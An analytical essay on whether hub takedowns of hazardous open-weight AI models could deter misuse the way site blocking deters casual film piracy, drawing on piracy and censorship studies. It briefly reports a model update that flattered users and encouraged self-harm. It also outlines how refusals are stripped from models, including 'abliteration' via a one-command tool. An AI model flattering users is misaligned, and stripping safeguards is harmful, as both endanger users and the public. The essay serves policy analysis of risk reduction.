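# Does friction that deters casual pirates also deter people seeking dangerous AI model weights?

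## What is the claim about pirates and dangerous model weights?

For more than two decades, copyright holders and governments have tried to reduce online piracy by closing websites that offer copied films and music, or making them hard to reach. AI now raises a similar problem, because anyone can download capable models from public websites, and some of those models could help a person do serious harm. Blocking a piracy site changes what some of its users do, so cutting off the hosting of dangerous models might also work. The usual objection is that most pirates are casual and can turn to a legal service, while the few people who want a dangerous model will keep looking until they find it.

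### Weights, hubs and derivatives

An AI model consists of its weights, which are numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has the files can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the weights private and let people use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights, and these models are called open-weight models.

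People usually get such models from a model hub, a website where users upload, search for and download model files. The largest is Hugging Face, which has been the main place for sharing open-weight models since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an analysis of its download history. Civitai is another hub, best known for image and video models.

A developer who finds a fault in a private model can withdraw it. OpenAI restored the earlier version of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, after outsiders found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. People who downloaded that model have it on their own disks, where it runs without any contact with OpenAI. Özcan, Petropoulos and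 Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe this as the lack of an "undo button".

Hubs also carry derivatives, which are models made by altering or repackaging other models. Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, and one relevant kind of derivative, the safety-stripped model, no longer refuses them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) lists several ways to make one. One is to train the model further on examples in which it complies. Another, called "abliteration", is to find the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and suppress it. Abliteration once required a working knowledge of the model's internals, but since late 2025 a free tool, Heretic, has done it with a single command.

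The other alteration is compression, which stores each weight less precisely. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at four bits, which is small enough for many laptops, though compression reduces quality somewhat. Without it, an open model can be too large for most people to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model being available and being accessible. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but by the paper's costings, running it took at least $200,000 worth of specialised chips, even at half its original precision.

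That gap is an example of friction, which is added time, effort, money, skill or risk in getting something that remains obtainable. Friction matters for safety only where the weights are hazardous, meaning they would materially help someone cause serious harm, whether the developer released them that way or someone changed them later. The usual measure of such help is uplift, or how much better a person does a harmful or dual-use task with the model than with whatever else they could have used. A model provides no uplift if it only repeats what a library book explains equally well.

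### Four kinds of enforcement

"Takedown" can mean several different measures. The narrowest is removing a file from a site that stays open. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its uploader had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that another safety-stripped GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up.

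Shutting down a site is far more drastic because it takes everything offline at once, including the search page, the comments and the instructions that helped visitors choose a file and use it. A court or a government can instead leave the site running and order internet providers to block their customers from reaching it. This doesn't affect people in other countries, and people inside the country can get round the block with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through somewhere else. A search engine or a hub can also make something harder to find by dropping it from its results, but anyone who already has the link can still use it.

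All four can end in displacement, where the activity moves to another site, tool or method instead of stopping, but they differ in how much disruption they cause first. Research on piracy deals largely with blocked and closed sites, whereas a hub that acts against a dangerous model will normally remove one file, and removed models can reappear. Closing or blocking Hugging Face would cut people off from a vast number of harmless models. So the comparison with piracy is already a little strained, even before considering who the users are.

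### The objection

Set out as premises, the objection runs:

1. Enforcement against piracy sites works on casual users, people with a weak motive who give up or switch when the cost rises a little.
2. It works on them because they have a legal substitute, such as a streaming subscription, that gives them roughly what they wanted.
3. People who seek hazardous weights are few and determined, and they have no such substitute.
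4. Therefore the effect does not transfer. These people will keep looking, and because copies survive, they will find one.

The first two premises belong to the study of copyright, while the other two resemble claims in recent writing on open-weight models. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that motivated actors can still obtain a model after hubs remove it if somebody has rehosted it or kept a copy. Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. According to 10a Labs, acting against one original upload removes one node in a network of mirrors and leaves the model in circulation. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya also wrote that restricting access will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

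Bengio and colleagues refer to motivated actors and Mishcon de Reya to sophisticated ones. The objection requires actors who are both, because determination keeps a person searching but does not by itself enable them to judge which of several files is genuine, get it running and do something dangerous with it.

The argument depends on the second premise more than it seems to. If pirates give up mainly because a cheap legal service is easy to reach, the deterrent effect disappears without that service. But some may give up because the search has become tedious, or because they fear a virus or a fine. Those reasons would apply equally to somebody looking for a model with no legal equivalent.

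### The reply

Those who defend takedowns need not deny that copies survive. Their case has premises of its own:

1. Some of the people who would misuse a hazardous model are casual, or unskilled, or both.
2. An unskilled person depends on others to strip the model, compress it, upload it and explain how to run it.
3. Enforcement can make each of those steps slower, or its product less visible, even when the original weights remain in circulation.
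4. Therefore enforcement can mean fewer unskilled users, slower derivatives and lower discoverability, even if it never stops a capable adversary.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) state the conclusion most directly in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, which covers video models that people use to make sexual images of others without consent. They argue that measures that add friction reduce harm even where perfect prevention is impossible, and they regard hubs as gatekeepers. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made a similar case to Stokel-Walker about hacking models, arguing that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but that this is quite different from offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed.

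Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) offer support for the second premise in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3. They sort potential misusers into four tiers: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They worry most about models passing from one tier to another, because a team able to remove a model's safeguards can release the result for ordinary users to download. They use this point mainly to argue for more caution before release, but it also bears on takedowns, since a hub may be able to interrupt the spread of such models.

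Several writers appear on both sides, which suggests that the two positions are closer than they sound. 10a Labs describes a removal as the loss of one node, but also observes that a model is not, in practice, available at scale to application developers if nobody has compressed and mirrored it. Bengio and colleagues call removal from hubs "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users" just before their remark about motivated actors. They cite only the Hugging Face page of one model, GPT-4chan, for this claim, so it is better read as a reasonable judgement than as a measured effect.

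Others want to raise the barrier. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, proposes that hubs share identifiers of the models they remove and track the mirrored copies. An identifier computed from the file itself catches exact duplicates, but compressing the model again produces a different file, so this kind of identifier would slow the least inventive uploaders first. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) discusses the refusals trained into models, which a user can strip out, and compares leaving a pistol on the table with locking it in a cabinet. The comparison fits hubs about as well.

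Neither side expects a takedown to stop a well-equipped group. The two sides disagree about how much harm comes from everyone else, and whether a takedown would make those people give up.

### Motivation and skill

Motivation and skill vary separately, and much of the confusion comes from ranking people on a single scale from harmless casual user to unstoppable expert.

| | Little skill | Much skill |
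|---|---|---|
| **Weak motive** | A pupil who tries an "undressing" app because a classmate sent the link | A programmer who strips a model's refusals out of curiosity and uploads the result |
| **Strong motive** | A lone extremist who wants to spread a disease and has never worked in a laboratory | An extortion gang with its own programmers and money for hardware |

A determined seeker is anyone in the bottom row, whatever their skill. A capable adversary belongs in the bottom right because they have the motive and also the skill or money to get, alter and use hazardous weights. The objection is strongest for capable adversaries. It is weaker for the extremist, who will search for as long as it takes but may be unable to use the weights they find unless someone else has prepared them.

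An extremist may well get the weights from a curious programmer who uploaded them. If a hub keeps deleting the uploads, a programmer with little at stake might stop, and the extremist would lose a supplier while remaining just as determined. Friction can therefore hinder a determined person by deterring a less motivated one. Whether this happens often depends on how many such suppliers there are and why they upload.

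Skill also has several components. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a potential attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. A virologist may not know how to run a model from the command line, and a machine-learning engineer may be unable to keep a cell culture alive. Zhang's attributes do not include motive, and the four tiers of Tse and colleagues also rank people by their means. Both schemes therefore describe what a person could do with a model, not how hard that person would try to get it.

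### Three kinds of hazardous model

The mix of people seeking a model depends on what it is for, and sexual deepfake tools draw the largest share of unskilled people. Kamachee and colleagues trace how this happened with images. A capable open-weight generator appeared in August 2022, followed a month later by software that could learn a particular person's face from three to five photographs, and then by simple applications that did the whole job in minutes. The user needs no training and often little resolve. The harm is done once the picture exists and starts to circulate, so each person who gives up may mean one fewer victim.

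The people who want cyberattack models are more varied, ranging from bored teenagers and small-time fraudsters to professional gangs and state agencies. Companies that test their own networks also want models that will write working attacks, so some of the demand is legal, and a hub cannot tell from a download whether the intended use is. Professional gangs and state agencies can remove a model's safeguards themselves. Less skilled users may depend heavily on finding a model with its safeguards already removed, though they could also use existing hacking tools or tricks for getting round a commercial chatbot's refusals.

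Biological models include general ones that can advise on laboratory work and specialised ones that help design proteins and genomes. Presumably, very few people want to use them to cause harm, and those who do are strongly motivated. Even with the model, they would still have to obtain materials and do the physical work. One success could be catastrophic, so the share of seekers who give up is a poor measure of safety. Suppose ten people are trying, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If friction makes five of them quit, it falls to about 41%. But if the five who quit would never have succeeded anyway, the risk stays the same.

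## Who stops pirating when a site is blocked or shut down, and who carries on?

The objection starts from the claim that enforcement works on casual users. Testing that claim requires following the same people before and after a site disappears, because researchers cannot tell from sales figures who changed their habits. Two studies have done this. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) covers three rounds of court-ordered blocking in the United Kingdom, and *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) covers a police raid that closed Brazil's busiest pirate streaming site. Both use records from panels whose members let software log the websites they visit.

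### How to measure the effect of a block

A nationwide block reaches everybody at once, so there is no untouched group for comparison. Both teams got round this by using each person's earlier visits to the site as a measure of how hard the block hit them. Someone who never went there lost nothing, someone who went twice a month lost a little, and someone who went every evening lost a lot. If the block changed people's habits, the change should grow with earlier use. In simplified form, the calculation is:

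change in a person's visits to legal sites = change shared by everyone + *b* × that person's earlier visits to the blocked site

The shared change includes anything that would have happened without the block, such as the spread of Netflix. *b* measures the effect of the block, which the full models express as a percentage for each earlier visit. This method works only if heavy and light users would have followed the same trend without the block, so the researchers also checked whether their trends differed in the months before it.

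The method suits the question about casual users. If the heaviest pirates were too committed for any block to deter them, *b* would tend towards zero, however many light users stopped pirating.

### The British blocks of 2014

In November 2014, under a court order, the six largest British internet providers blocked 53 sites that offered pirated films and television. Danaher and colleagues had data on 24,620 people from three months before the blocks to three months after. Visits to the blocked sites fell by 88%. For each extra monthly visit a person had made to those sites before the blocks, their use of paid streaming services rose by about 1% more than it otherwise would have. Averaged over everyone who had used the sites, the rise was 12%, or 7% if people who joined or left the panel partway through are included.

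The rise amounts to only about one extra session per person every four to six months, because these people did not stream much to begin with. Some of it seems to have come from new customers. Among people who had not visited a paid service in the previous three months, the blocks raised the chance of subscribing by an estimated 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, though the researchers had to infer subscriptions from visits.

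Danaher and colleagues found that heavier users of the blocked sites turned disproportionately to legal ones, which is a problem for the objection. They had considered it possible that the people who pirated most would be the least likely to pay, because they liked piracy most. The table gives average monthly visits per person before and after the blocks.

| Earlier monthly visits to the blocked sites | People | Blocked sites | Other pirate sites | Paid streaming |
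|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 19,525 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 3.7 → 4.5 | 1.5 → 2.2 |
| 1–5 | 3,323 | 1.9 → 0.5 | 9.9 → 7.9 | 1.4 → 2.2 |
| 5–10 | 798 | 6.8 → 1.3 | 20.6 → 11.8 | 2.4 → 2.7 |
| 10–50 | 852 | 20.2 → 3.6 | 47.0 → 24.9 | 2.6 → 3.1 |
| Over 50 | 122 | 84.7 → 15.6 | 179.2 → 62.1 | 1.0 → 3.2 |

The 122 people in the bottom row tripled their visits to paid services. They remained the heaviest pirates by a wide margin, though their visits to pirate sites of all kinds fell from 264 a month to about 78. Some of that fall would probably have happened without any block, because people selected for three unusually busy months tend to be less busy in the next three.

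However, the averages don't rise steadily from row to row. People who had made between 5 and 50 visits a month increased their paid streaming by less than people who had hardly used the blocked sites. The regression is a better guide than these raw averages because it compares each person with their own past. Even so, the finding about heavy users may depend heavily on a very small group.

The fall in visits to other pirate sites is less certain, because heavier users were already cutting back on those sites before November. Danaher and colleagues reran the calculation on the early months alone, as if the blocks had come sooner, and still found an "effect" between half and two-thirds the size of the estimate for the actual blocks. They concluded that their method probably overstates the change and made no claim about how big it was. The same problem may affect *Website Blocking Revisited*,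 an earlier analysis of these blocks by Smith, one of the team, which put the fall in total piracy among affected users at 22%. Paid streaming showed no such earlier trend, and Smith's estimate for it, a 6% rise, is close to the later one.

### Heavy users and determined users

*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2018), a working version of the British study, appears to reach the opposite conclusion about heavy users. It sorted the 24,620 people into five groups by how much they watched, legally and illegally. Paid streaming rose with earlier use of the blocked sites only among the lightest viewers, who made up 89% of the panel. The two groups of heavy pirates, 1,465 people in all, showed no such link. The paper concludes that blocks are most likely to change the behaviour of people with no strong commitment to either legal or pirate viewing,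 which is very nearly the objection's first premise.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the 2018 calculation ran separately within each group and so compared heavy pirates with even heavier ones. It included few heavy pirates and could not show whether, as a group, they moved more or less than everyone else. It is therefore still unclear whether heavy users are easier or harder to move than light ones. But some very heavy users did move, which is evidence against treating the amount someone pirates as a sign of how determined they are.

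The amount someone pirates might mislead because it records how much they take when it is easy, not how much trouble they would go to if it became harder. A person who watches three pirated films a night because the site is bookmarked may switch to Netflix the week the bookmark stops working. Someone who wants one documentary that no service sells may visit a pirate site only once a year, but spend a whole weekend looking for another copy if that site disappears. A count of visits would wrongly suggest that the first person is harder to deter. Similarly, a long history of downloads from a model hub would not identify someone determined to get hazardous weights.

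### Why blocking one site did so little

The heaviest British pirates reacted differently in 2012, when the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular pirate site. It was a torrent site, which lists files that users copy from one another's computers. Visits to it fell by 80 to 95%, but Danaher and colleagues found no lasting rise in legal viewing. Users moved to other torrent sites, and some used virtual private networks (VPNs) to get round the block.

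For this round, the researchers had only averages for ten groups of users. The heaviest group visited The Pirate Bay about 231 times a month before the block. Afterwards, its visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103 a month, and its visits to VPN sites rose from 0.6 to 1.7. Danaher and colleagues say in the 2018 version that this group accounts for much of the measured rise in VPN use. Under a stricter statistical test suited to so few groups, the move to other torrent sites is still statistically significant, but the rise in VPN use is not.

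Very heavy users kept pirating in 2012, but some of them started paying in 2014, probably because they had lost one familiar site in 2012 and lost dozens in 2014. That seems more likely than a large drop in their interest in free films over two years. The round of blocking in November 2013 supports this explanation. Providers blocked 19 sites, and affected users increased their visits to paid services by about 8%, although that result is only marginal under the stricter test. The pattern also fits a theoretical model in which enforcement changes little until it makes piracy difficult enough.

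The friction Danaher and colleagues have in mind is the effort of finding another pirate site, learning to use it, and deciding whether its files are likely to carry a virus. Most users who lose one site already know another, but when nineteen sites become unavailable, many users don't know an alternative, and a well-known legal service begins to look like less trouble.

Fear could produce the same pattern, since a large wave of blocks might convince people that the authorities had become serious about piracy. The researchers tried to distinguish the two explanations by checking which unblocked sites lost visitors in 2013. Visits fell at cyberlockers, which store the pirated files themselves, but not at torrent sites. Frightened users should have avoided both. Lost access to links could explain the difference, because the blocks had cut off several directories of links to cyberlockers, which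 would make cyberlockers harder to use without affecting torrent sites.

The argument relies on ruling out other explanations, and nobody observed the users searching. The fall in cyberlocker visits also loses statistical significance under the stricter test. Netflix reached Britain only in January 2012, so people who lost access to The Pirate Bay that May had a less familiar legal alternative than people who lost access to 19 sites the following year. The 2018 version reports that many people already used legal services in 2012 and did not use them more after the block. It adds that these services became better known between 2013 and 2014 without making the second large wave of blocks more effective. This makes it less likely that better legal services explain the whole difference, though they could still explain part of it.

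### Knowing where else to look

If people stop pirating because they would have to search for another site, those who already know one should carry on. The best evidence for this comes from Germany, where in June 2011 the authorities closed kino.to, a directory of links that accounted for about 79% of the country's illegal streaming traffic. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me if You Can*, tracked 5,000 internet users in Germany and 15,000 in France, Italy and the UK. Hardly anyone outside Germany used kino.to, so the users in the other three countries gave them an unaffected comparison group, which the British and Brazilian researchers lacked.

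After kino.to was shut down, its former users made 27% fewer visits to pirate sites, a much smaller drop than the loss of such a dominant site would suggest. About 43% of them had also been using other pirate sites, and these people increased their visits to the remaining sites more than those who had relied on kino.to alone. Only those who had relied on kino.to alone showed any move towards legal viewing, with a 2.6% rise in visits to cinema websites. Aguiar and colleagues point out that people who already use several pirate sites may differ in other ways, such as being younger or keener on technology. Even so, this is fairly direct evidence that knowing about other sites helps people carry on pirating.

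The Brazilian raid is a less direct test, but it comes with more information about who the users were. MegafilmesHD drew about 60 million visits a month and listed some 150,000 links to films and programmes, nearly all in Portuguese or with Portuguese subtitles. The federal police closed it in November 2015, but the files it linked to stayed online. Danaher and colleagues followed 2,557 people, about 40% of whom had used the site. After the closure, those users visited rival link sites 20% more often and spent 61% more time on them. They also visited Netflix 6% more often and spent 11% more time on it. They did not move to torrent sites or cyberlockers, which suggests that they looked for something that worked like the site they had lost.

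Panel members had reported their sex, age, social class and employment. Professional-class users moved to other pirate link sites more than the rest did, and unemployed users moved less. Danaher and colleagues explain this by the effort of finding and switching to a new site, which they say falls with education and digital literacy. They say income then affects whether people pay for a legal service. That fits the Netflix figures, in which unemployed users added less viewing time than others. If unemployed users neither found new pirate sites nor paid, some of them presumably watched less, or watched on televisions and phones that the panel did not record.

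This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only about a tenth of the panel, roughly 250 people, was unemployed, and perhaps 100 of those had used MegafilmesHD. The researchers had no direct measure of education, income or skill at searching. They ran 32 tests, comparing eight personal characteristics across two kinds of site by both visits and minutes, and did not adjust their p-values for the number of tests. With that many, one or two would normally look significant by chance. The professional-class result appears in visits but is not statistically significant in minutes. The only difference that would remain significant after a strict correction is that women made fewer additional visits to rival pirate sites than men. The researchers suggest that women are less willing to continue once reminded that piracy is illegal, which has nothing to do with searching.

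Age made no difference in Brazil, although a Portuguese study found that blocking reduced piracy less in households with younger members. In Germany, Aguiar and colleagues found little sign that the effects varied between demographic groups. The German finding about prior knowledge therefore deserves more weight than the Brazilian finding about class.

Together they make it reasonable to think that skill at searching is a better predictor of who carries on than how much someone pirated before. The first premise would then need rewording, because enforcement would be stopping people who cannot easily find a replacement, including some who had been heavy users. For AI models, friction would filter people more by skill than by motive. Someone who can track down a removed model on an unfamiliar site is probably also better than most at getting it running, so those who drop out would tend to be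 less capable. But this is an extrapolation from film viewers, some of whom had Netflix to fall back on.

### Who paid for the research, and how long the effect lasts

The British and Brazilian studies both come from a Carnegie Mellon University research programme that receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association, a Hollywood trade body that is a leading campaigner for site blocking. *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, a 2024 article on the file-sharing news site TorrentFreak, reports that the gifts have totalled several million dollars since 2012 and have recently been $1 million a year. Danaher told TorrentFreak that the programme guarantees the right to publish whatever the results show. It is somewhat reassuring that the team published the Pirate Bay result, which was unwelcome to supporters of blocking.

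The same team has repeated the study in India and Brazil, though independent confirmation would be better. According to TorrentFreak, visits to legal services rose by 8.1% after India blocked 380 sites in 2019, by 3.1% after it blocked 173 more in 2020, and by 5.2% after Brazil blocked 174 in 2021. Aguiar and colleagues, who report no film-industry funding, found no overall rise in legal viewing. But they studied the loss of a single site in Germany, three years before Netflix arrived there, so their result does not contradict the findings on blocking many sites at once.

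A more serious gap is that the British and Brazilian researchers observed only about three months after each event. Danaher told TorrentFreak that longer studies are hard to arrange because the number of people who stay in a panel shrinks quickly as the period grows. There is reason to expect the effect to fade somewhat, because a person who has found a new site and learned to trust it doesn't have to search again until that site goes too. In Germany, where the data cover six months, piracy among former kino.to users partly recovered from about the fifth week, shortly after a successor called kinoX.to opened. TorrentFreak also mentions an Italian study of more than two dozen sites that found a similar relapse.

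People can also learn about pirate sites without searching for them. Aguiar and colleagues identified 100 Germans who had never used kino.to but read news about its closure. Their visits to pirate sites rose by about 35%, from a very low level. The rise was concentrated among readers of articles that named other pirate sites or said that viewers faced no legal risk.

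## Does friction still work when there is no legal alternative?

A simple model of the choice suggests that friction can deter people even without a legal alternative, although a good substitute makes it more effective. The objection's second premise is instead that pirates give up because a legal service gives them roughly what they wanted.

### A threshold model

Suppose people measure what they want in hours of effort. A person looks for an item if:

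value of the item − cost of getting it > value of the best substitute

In other words, the item's net value, which is its value minus the substitute's value, must outweigh the effort of getting it. A small increase in effort deters people for whom the net value only just outweighed the effort before, but makes no difference to people for whom it is far higher.

In an invented example, 1,000 casual users would each spend up to 10 hours finding a pirated film rather than use a legal substitute, with their limits spread evenly from 0 to 10 hours. If the film takes one hour to find, 900 of them look for it. If enforcement raises that to four hours, 600 do, so a third of the seekers stop. Without the legal substitute, which was worth three hours to each user, the limits rise to between 3 and 13 hours, and the same enforcement cuts the number of seekers from 1,000 to 900, or by a tenth. Ten other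 people, who would spend 100 hours or more, keep looking in both cases.

| | Cost of 1 hour | Cost of 4 hours | Cost of 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual seekers, with the substitute | 900 | 600 | 300 |
| Casual seekers, without it | 1,000 | 900 | 600 |
| Determined seekers, either way | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In this example, losing the substitute has the same effect as cutting three hours from the search for the film. Friction still deters people, but the search must now take seven hours instead of four to bring the number of casual seekers down to 600. The ten determined people would start to drop out only when the search took about 100 hours.

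Whether friction works without a legal alternative depends on how much people want the item. Someone who would download a safety-stripped model out of curiosity might think it worth only ten minutes of effort, so a half-hour search would put them off even if they had no alternative.

The example also assumes that everyone needs the same effort, but an engineer may need ten minutes for something that takes a beginner a weekend. The model predicts who will try but not who will succeed. It also assumes that people know in advance how much effort they will need, when they actually find out as they search. Some will carry on because they feel close, and others will stop because they wrongly conclude that no copy is left.

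Someone who can't find a pirated film may decide that the best substitute is whatever is on television, or going to bed, rather than a legal copy. If the second premise is right, pirates who stop should switch to legal services. Some should stop without switching if people also give up because they run out of patience.

### Pirates who stopped without switching

Reis, Godinho de Matos and Ferreira (2024) tested this in *Controlling digital piracy via domain name system blocks* by studying a country where internet providers blocked pirate sites in batches without needing a court order. They do not name the country, but TorrentFreak infers in *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* that it is Portugal.

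The blocks used the domain name system (DNS), which translates a website's name into its numerical address. The provider's DNS server stops giving out the address of a blocked site. This is very mild friction, because a customer can get round it by switching to another company's server, which is free and takes a few minutes for anyone who knows how.

A telecoms company gave the researchers anonymous records for a random sample of 100,000 subscribers. The records covered internet traffic, television viewing, spending on films on demand, and use of BitTorrent, a common file-sharing system. According to TorrentFreak, which describes an early version of the paper, BitTorrent users uploaded and downloaded less after the blocks, and their traffic did not noticeably recover. The researchers found no statistically significant change in the use of paid legal alternatives. Television viewing rose by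 only two or three minutes.

So piracy seems to have fallen without a matching move to legal services. Some of the fall could still be people switching to other sources. Uploads fell by more than downloads, and the researchers suggest that some people may have moved to pirate streaming sites, where viewers do not upload anything, or to legal streaming services that the data did not cover. Few such legal services were available in the country at the time, so probably not many people moved to them, but more could have moved to pirate streaming. Streaming a film also downloads data, so the fall in downloads suggests that some households were also watching less. It isn't proof, because streamed copies are often smaller files, so downloads could fall even if people watched just as much.

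The finding about legal viewing is less certain than the fall in traffic. In an earlier conference version, *The Impact of DNS Blocks on Digital Piracy Activity*, Reis, Godinho de Matos and Ferreira (2017) reported that the blocks had increased the use of some legal alternatives. The change between versions suggests that any increase was small and depended on how the data were analysed. In Britain, where Netflix was already available, the larger waves of blocking increased paid streaming. The threshold model would predict both results, since people can switch to a legal service only where a reasonable one exists.

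Some users learned to get round the blocks. Google searches for "VPN", "proxy" and "DNS" rose sharply when the blocks began and returned to normal after a few months. TorrentFreak thinks this is because most persistent pirates had found a way in by then, though people may instead have lost interest. The 2017 version reports that districts with more of these searches also had a larger share of active BitTorrent users after the blocks. This is only a correlation, and districts with keener pirates would probably have had more of both anyway.

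Once someone has changed their DNS setting to get around one block, further blocks of the same kind add no friction, because the new setting works for every site that their internet provider blocks in this way. TorrentFreak's *Portugal Remains a Piracy Hotspot Despite Blocking Thousands of Sites* reports that the Portuguese internet providers' association was still describing pirate streaming as a major problem and suggesting financial penalties for users.

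In another experiment, reported in *The effect of subscription video-on-demand on piracy*, a telecoms company gave randomly chosen households that had used BitTorrent 45 days of free on-demand access to a bundle of film and television channels. Their television viewing rose by 4.6% on average, and they downloaded less from the internet. Downloads are only a rough measure of piracy, but the random selection makes this good evidence that a better legal alternative reduces downloading even when piracy gets no harder.

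### Friction in Chinese censorship

Research on censorship in China covers a wider range of cases, including some where people had no good replacement for what they lost. People can fairly easily use a VPN to get around the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. But Margaret Roberts (2017), a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, said in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that only about 3–5% of urban residents reported using one.

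Roberts separates censorship by fear, which threatens people with punishment, from censorship by friction, which makes information hard enough to get that most people don't bother. Surveys asked internet users who knew they could get round the firewall why they had not done so. Many said they had no reason to, did not know how or found it too much trouble, and very few mentioned fear.

The people who got around the firewall tended to be younger, richer, better educated and much more interested in politics than those who didn't, which is why Roberts calls it a regressive tax. In the threshold model, they probably both valued foreign information more and found it easier to get, so we can't tell from the surveys how much each factor mattered. The surveys do support the idea that people who persist despite friction are more capable than those it deters.

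The firewall is still an imperfect example of friction without a substitute. Roberts cites attractive Chinese websites as one reason so few people evade it. Someone who cannot use Twitter can use Weibo, a similar Chinese service, which may be just as good for chatting with friends or following celebrities. Weibo is a poor replacement for censored political news, but that matters only to people who want such news.

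Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, removed nearly all the friction to find out how many people want uncensored internet access. They recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and set aside the 331 who already used a tool to get around the firewall. They offered two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to a fast, reliable tool that took less than a minute to set up.

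Among students who received only this offer, 53% activated the tool, even after six rounds of reminders. At the same time, the researchers gave 100 students a free account with Youku, a Chinese video service, and 86% activated it within a week, so missed emails cannot explain much of the low take-up of the tool. Those who used the tool regularly spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

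Lack of interest, more than the firewall, kept most of these students from reading foreign news. The experiment excluded students who had already found a way around the firewall, so its results describe the less motivated majority. Something similar may be true of AI models. Most people who have never downloaded a safety-stripped model would probably ignore one even if it were one click away, so friction does not explain their lack of interest.

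However, interest can grow with exposure. Chen and Yang also sent some students newsletters about foreign news sites, which had little effect. They then sent four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find only by visiting the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students began reading it for an average of 5.6 minutes a week. In the 14 months after the encouragement ended, they spent 4.4 minutes a week more on it than students who had received only the free tool. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access.

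Trying the newspaper had made the students value it more. Friction may therefore also stop people from discovering that they want something, an effect the threshold model leaves out. Someone who never tries a safety-stripped model won't learn whether it is useful to them. It is hard to know how far this finding about students applies to people considering a crime, but it could matter for those who are merely curious.

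### The sudden Instagram block

The Chinese government blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Instagram was already popular in mainland China and had no close Chinese equivalent. Roberts and a colleague, William Hobbs, studied what its users did next. They counted the people whose posts carried a location in mainland China. After the block, those people could only have been posting through a VPN or a similar tool.

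About 53% of the daily Instagram users in the sample kept using it after the block. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth among free iPhone downloads in China within a day, and Roberts believes people downloaded millions of VPNs in all. The users who stayed on Instagram had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left, which suggests they had more to lose.

This is strong evidence that ordinary people will learn to get round a block when they lose something they value and cannot replace. Most had probably never needed a VPN before. But nearly half of Instagram's users stopped, even though it had no close substitute and getting round the block took only modest effort. Under the second premise, we would expect far fewer to give up. Some people may have kept using Instagram but stopped posting or sharing their location, so the count is imperfect, but the loss is too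 large to dismiss.

The 53% is not directly comparable with the 3–5% of urban residents who reported using a VPN, because it covers only people who already used Instagram. A sudden rise in demand for blocked information can also increase VPN use, even when the firewall stays the same. Stanford FSI's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* reports that VPN downloads jumped in 2015 after a chemical explosion in the city of Tianjin, when people wanted news of the disaster.

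The VPNs that people used to get around the Instagram block also gave them access to every other blocked site. Many of the new VPN users went on to Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia pages that the government had been blocking for years. Most seem to have come for entertainment, but some began reading about politics. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect and expect it to be strongest when a block is sudden, the service is hard to replace and people face little risk of punishment.

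Closing or blocking a whole model hub would meet the first two conditions. Many developers with harmless projects would have to look elsewhere for models, perhaps to torrents or less careful hubs, and some would come across models that the original hub had removed. Removing a single file would interrupt far fewer people's habits. On this evidence, narrow takedowns are less likely than closing or blocking a hub to teach people how to get around restrictions.

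### What a seeker of hazardous weights could use instead

People looking for hazardous weights have several alternatives, despite the objection that they have no substitute like Netflix. How good these alternatives are depends on what the person is trying to do and how much they can already do.

The easiest legal alternative is a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and comes with safeguards. Hosted models can be very capable. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger restrictions because, given suitable tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human direction. Such a model may be better than anything a student who needs help with code, or a company that wants routine security advice, could run themselves. It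 may also suit a fraudster who wants a polite, fluent email, since the request looks innocent. It is a poor substitute for anyone whose requests it will refuse, or who does not want the developer to have a record of them.

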